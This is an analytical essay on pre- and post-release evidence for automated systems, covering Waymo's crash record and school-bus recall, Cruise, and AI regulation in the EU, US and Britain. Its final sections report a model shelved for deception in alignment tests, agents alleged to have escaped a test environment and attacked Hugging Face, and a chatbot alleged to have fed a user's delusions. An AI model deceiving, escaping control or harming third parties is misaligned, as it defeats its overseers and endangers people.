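About half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that caused injury.

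Whether that is a benefit depends on what the taxi replaces. Suppose a third of Waymo's miles are empty and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. Each passenger mile then comes with half a mile of empty driving, so injury crashes per passenger mile fall by 73% instead of 82%.

None of these corrections is nearly large enough to reverse the result. Waymo's record is strong evidence that, on the city streets it covers, its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

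### The school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were driving past such buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

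Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. In December it filed a recall of more than 3,000 cars, with that update as the remedy.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether Waymo's software update was adequate for 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA hasn't concluded that the update failed, and Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

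A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures. Even if one of these cars had seriously injured a child, serious crashes would have risen from three to four and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%, a change no reader of the dashboard would have noticed.

Smart Cities Dive quotes a statement from the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who wants people to judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for crash rates, but the federal investigation followed a video from Atlanta that showed a fault that could not be seen in the crash data.

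The argument before release should have been better at exposing this fault, because the rule about school buses is written down and one of Waymo's own criteria requires tests for each applicable rule. According to NHTSA, the defect could cause a car to pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. A test that ended once the car had stopped, or that checked only whether the car hit anybody, would have missed the defect.

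Waymo released its fix within weeks of the start of the investigation, much faster than a carmaker could replace a faulty part in 3,000 cars. But the speed of an update is no evidence that it works. The number of later incidents doesn't settle the question either, because Waymo's fleet was growing and schools had started watching for violations. Invented numbers show the difficulty:

| | Encounters with stopped buses | Violations | Rate |
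|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20,000 | 40 | 1 in 500 |
| After the update | 60,000 | 60 | 1 in 1,000 |

Here 60% of the violations come after the update, even though it halved the violation rate. The update still hasn't fixed the problem if the car passes one stopped bus in every thousand.

To judge the fix, people need to know how many violations there were and how many stopped buses the cars met. Favarò and colleagues mention success rates per encounter as a measure of how well cars follow traffic rules, so Waymo may well have these numbers. The public doesn't have them, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing, points out that even the total number of incidents is hidden. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars pass at most one stopped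 bus in 10,000.

The lack of citations since March is encouraging but weaker evidence, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it. Schools also close for much of the summer, which leaves fewer chances for violations.

Taking every car off the road until the fix is proven could do more harm than good. Waymo (2026) estimates that its fleet prevents one serious crash every eight days. By that estimate, stopping the fleet for 40 weeks of school would lead to about 35 more serious crashes. Waymo could instead keep its cars away from school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day. Its criteria allow a partial suspension, and a stopping rule for one specific fault should normally suspend only the driving that the fault affects.

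### Cruise

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise then halted driverless service across the country.

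One crash is weak evidence about a fleet's average crash rate. Cruise's cars might have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise, unlike Waymo, didn't publish suitable mileage figures. Cruise's incomplete reports of the crash damaged its argument more than the crash did. Once regulators learn that a company left out the worst part of one crash, they can no longer trust its reports of the others, and an argument from outcomes depends on those reports.

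Waymo's record depends on company reports too. Operators write the descriptions of their own crashes and often redact parts of them. Jang used a language model to work out from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model's answer matched in only seven of these, apparently because it followed the operators' wording.

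Serious crashes are harder to misreport, since they involve police, hospitals and often lawyers. Waymo would have to be hiding dozens of them for its cars to be no safer than human drivers. The company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can compare them with federal records. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus leaves no such record unless the bus has a camera.

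### Releasing cars that are only slightly safer

Waymo had no large driverless record when it opened its service in 2020. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND examined whether a company could justify releasing cars at that stage if it believed they were only a little safer than human drivers. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer with waiting for cars that are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over the following decades. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

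A simplified version shows why. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, roughly 3,500 people die each year on a tenth of those miles. If driverless cars took over that tenth and were 10% safer, they would save 350 lives a year. Suppose that cars 90% safer will arrive in ten years whether or not the first ones are released now. Releasing the first cars now would then save 3,500 more lives over the decade than waiting.

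The result depends on the better cars arriving on time, because they save 3,150 lives a year, 2,800 more than the first cars. If early crashes caused a public backlash that delayed the better cars by 15 months, the entire gain would be lost. If experience on the road brought them forward by as much, the gain would double. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes, the Cruise crash and one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down those programmes. Waymo kept expanding, however, so a backlash against one company needn't delay the others.

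The calculation also assumes that the first cars are 10% safer. Confirming this from deaths on the road would take roughly 50 billion miles of driving, or more than 200 years at Waymo's recent pace of four million miles a week. The company would have to rely instead on its tests and safety case, which it has a financial interest in believing. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, they would kill 350 more people a year.

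Extra traffic could also offset the safety gains. If cheap taxis led people to travel 11% further, cars that are 10% safer would save no lives overall. With cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be, people would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel the reduction in injury crashes.

Finally, total deaths can fall while some people face more risk. Suppose 600 of the 3,500 people who die are pedestrians. If driverless cars prevented 580 deaths among people in vehicles but killed 230 more pedestrians, they would still save 350 lives overall. Many people would find that unacceptable, particularly for pedestrians who never use the taxis. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore includes legal and ethical questions in the decision, along with technical safety. Waymo's record shows no sign of this problem, since its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured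 pedestrians.

Kalra and Groves therefore make a good case against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for trusting a company that expects its cars to be slightly better than human drivers. The case for Waymo continuing today doesn't depend on their argument, because its cars are much more than 10% safer on the streets where it has a record.

### The four questions

Injury crashes on city streets pass the measurement test, largely because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, which federal rules don't require. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the head of the insurers' institute warns that the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion. Deaths remain too rare to compare. Violations around school buses fail the test for everyone outside Waymo and the regulator until someone publishes how often its cars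 encounter school buses.

Waymo's strongest claim is about adaptability. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it argued that operating the cars itself lets it detect and correct problems faster than a company that sells its products to consumers. The school-bus update is a reason for caution, because a year later the regulator was still asking whether the update had worked.

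Waymo has the resilience to absorb the cost of a crash, and a passenger who knows the figures can reasonably accept the risk, but a child crossing in front of a school bus hasn't agreed to it. Safer cars probably benefit children on average, but that doesn't excuse a known and avoidable danger at the bus stop.

People who care only about the number of injuries should have no objection to agnosis. Others believe that a car that can't reliably stop for a school bus shouldn't drive near one, no matter how few people it injures elsewhere, and traffic law supports their view.

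Under Rodu and Baiocchi's rule, the failures on resilience and agnosis mean that Waymo needs an argument from the model before release. Waymo accepts that it has to decide before release whether its cars are safe. But the people at risk can't examine an argument whose targets are secret. For school buses, Waymo could publish the violation rate it considers acceptable, the tests the updated software passed, and the number of stopped buses its cars have encountered since the update.

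## What the law asks for before and after release

Waymo decides for itself whether a new version of its software is safe enough. US federal rules let carmakers certify their own vehicles without prior approval, and the regulator acts afterwards, as it did with the school-bus recall. Other laws require more before a system is used, or make it easier for an injured person to get compensation later.

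| | Before use | Afterwards | What an injured person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU | Risk management, tests and a conformity assessment | Monitoring, incident reports, fines | An explanation; damages only under other laws |
| AI used by US federal agencies | Tests and an impact assessment, unless waived | Monitoring, and a duty to stop if the risk is too great | A review or appeal |
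| Medical devices in the US | Usually, equivalence to a device already on sale | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Damages, though seldom after the strictest review |
| Driverless cars in Britain | Government authorisation | Government monitoring, with power to suspend | Compensation from an insurer |

In December 2026, the EU's high-risk duties and much of the British scheme still lie in the future.

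### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an algorithm mainly by its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit and triaging emergency patients. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, including medical devices.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to identify foreseeable risks and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. It also has to document the design and the training data. The Act therefore requires both an argument from the model and test results. The provider has to show that the system complies, but for most Annex III uses it carries out the conformity assessment itself. A benefits algorithm, for example, is mostly checked by the staff of the company selling it, unless an authority later asks for the file.

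The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It defines an AI system as one that can infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Averaging people's income, as Robodebt did, is such a rule regardless of how much harm it causes.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

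Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives a private company a reason not to change an old design, even one that needs repair.

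A provider may test a high-risk system on real people before selling it, under conditions that resemble van de Poel's. People generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A benefits agency can meet that last condition by restoring a payment, but an emergency department can't reverse a delay for a patient who has already deteriorated. A test can last six months, with one six-month extension, so a hospital that needed 15 months to detect a small benefit would have to recruit other hospitals to the test.

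After release, the provider has to follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. The 2026 regulation dropped the European Commission's power to impose a standard plan. Instead, the Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

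A person affected by a high-risk decision can ask the organisation that made it for an explanation and can complain to the authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. A separate EU directive on defective products applies to software sold after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a triage system might therefore win damages under it, but someone wrongly refused benefits would have to use other national law.

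### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that, in health care, the memorandum presumes AI is high-impact when used for diagnosis, risk assessment or the allocation of care under public insurance.

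Agencies had 365 days to document that they follow minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. The tests have to simulate the outcomes expected in real use. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data may test the system by sending it queries and observing the answers. A black box can therefore qualify, and the memorandum gives more weight to evidence from outcomes than to an argument about how the model works.

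The OMB memorandum also requires each agency to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and to stop using AI whose risks it can't properly reduce. But it sets no numerical threshold, so an agency that never decides how many wrongful refusals are too many can always call its system's performance appropriate.

The agency has to justify the system mainly to itself. Its chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, explains that agencies must publish these waivers and report them to OMB. Outsiders can then at least see which practices an agency has waived.

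*A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation* notes that people harmed by a decision should get a timely remedy or appeal. The memorandum gives them no right to damages. A successful appeal can also leave the fault in place. When Robodebt recipients won their cases, the government kept averaging incomes.

### Medical devices in the United States

The maker of a medical device has to satisfy the FDA before selling it, but the requirements depend on the type of review. Most AI devices go through 510(k) review, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually based on clinical evidence.

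Under a law passed in 2016, software that advises doctors doesn't count as a device, and so avoids review altogether, if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. This favors models whose reasoning can be inspected, so a published formula may qualify but a black box probably can't. The exemption rests on the assumption that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, which the apartment-price experiments give some reason to doubt.

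After release, manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports can miss a slow decline in accuracy, and few AI devices have a plan for monitoring it.

Whether a patient can recover damages over a medical device depends partly on how much the manufacturer had to prove before release. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let an injured patient sue over a device cleared through 510(k), because the FDA had reviewed whether the device was equivalent to an existing one, not whether it was safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred most state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. Patients therefore get a stricter check beforehand or a better chance of damages later, but seldom both. This exchange is reasonable only if the check is good, and the check can go out of date when a manufacturer keeps changing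 its software.

### Driverless cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an argument for a car's safety before release. Under the scheme, a car can drive itself on public roads only if the government has authorised it as able to travel safely and legally. The government must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with these cars than without them.

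This comparison is harder to pass than the one Waymo uses, whose human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The word "legally" means the requirement also covers traffic violations that injure nobody, such as those Waymo's cars committed around school buses.

A company seeking authorisation for a new car has no record of the car in use, so it has to rely on tests and a safety case. The Act makes a named company responsible for how each authorised car drives. That company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, which addresses the failure that did the most damage to Cruise. The government has to monitor the cars' performance and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

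The law's strongest protections are for people who are hurt. Under a 2018 act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find the software error or show that the company was careless. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole 2024 Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

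### General-purpose models

A hospital or benefits office may now ask a general-purpose language model for advice instead of buying an algorithm built for the task. Several American states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most powerful models, called frontier models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer must also post a report before it makes a new frontier model available to others (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act is similar, and a later amendment brought it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

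The deadlines and penalties appear in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* and Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) for California, and in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and a news report by CIO Dive for New York:

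| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
| First annual state report on incidents | By January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

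Neither law specifies how safe a model has to be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Making these voluntary promises enforceable is an improvement, though it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue.

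Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the rule that lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, so the public sees only part of the argument. Developers have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These laws also leave out most of the harms that a hospital or benefits office would worry about. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as weapons, serious crimes or a model escaping its developer's control. A language model that gives poor triage advice could harm far more than 50 patients, one at a time in different hospitals, without meeting that definition. Dealing with those injuries would still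 fall to the hospitals and any medical-device rules. Injured patients also receive no money directly under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can collect its penalties.

There is still little evidence on compliance, partly because the first state reports aren't due until January. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, a claim OpenAI disputed. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

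The federal government has taken a less formal route. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

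A developer under this system has to satisfy officials without a published standard to follow. Outsiders can't tell whether the government is asking for excellent evidence, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The system also offers nothing to people whom a model later harms.

### A shelved model and a lawsuit

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

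This is how an argument before release should work. Tests showed that the model did not meet the required standard, without any member of the public having to be harmed. The evidence came from the model's behaviour rather than from an understanding of how it works, so it is closer to a test on past records than to a doctor reading a formula. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to follow that standard only if its published framework included it, and OpenAI could have written a lower one.

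California's lawsuit concerns harm that had already happened. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when notified by Hugging Face.

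The attack took place during testing, so a law that requires evidence before release would have applied too late. Unlike an ordinary test on past records, which can't hurt anyone, a test of an agent that can reach the internet is already a kind of deployment. SB 53 does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and may exclude a loss of control that injures nobody.

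The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It mainly claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards for the experiments and used a flawed test environment. In effect, California is arguing from the model after the failure, by claiming that people who understood the system could have predicted it. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

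The state now has the burden of proof, while OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The attorney general served a subpoena in September, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered with little more than public information and heavily edited documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming, but we can't tell how often such failures occur or whether they are becoming rarer without knowing the number of test runs and how serious each incident was.

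A state can sue when scattered victims would not, which addresses one of Shavell's main doubts about relying on lawsuits. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Such an order could protect people from future experiments, but penalties paid to the state don't compensate Hugging Face for what already happened.

People with injuries of their own have to sue separately. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She alleges that the chatbot worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence, and that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. She has to show what the product did and why OpenAI is responsible for it, whereas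 a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Britain can simply claim from an insurer.
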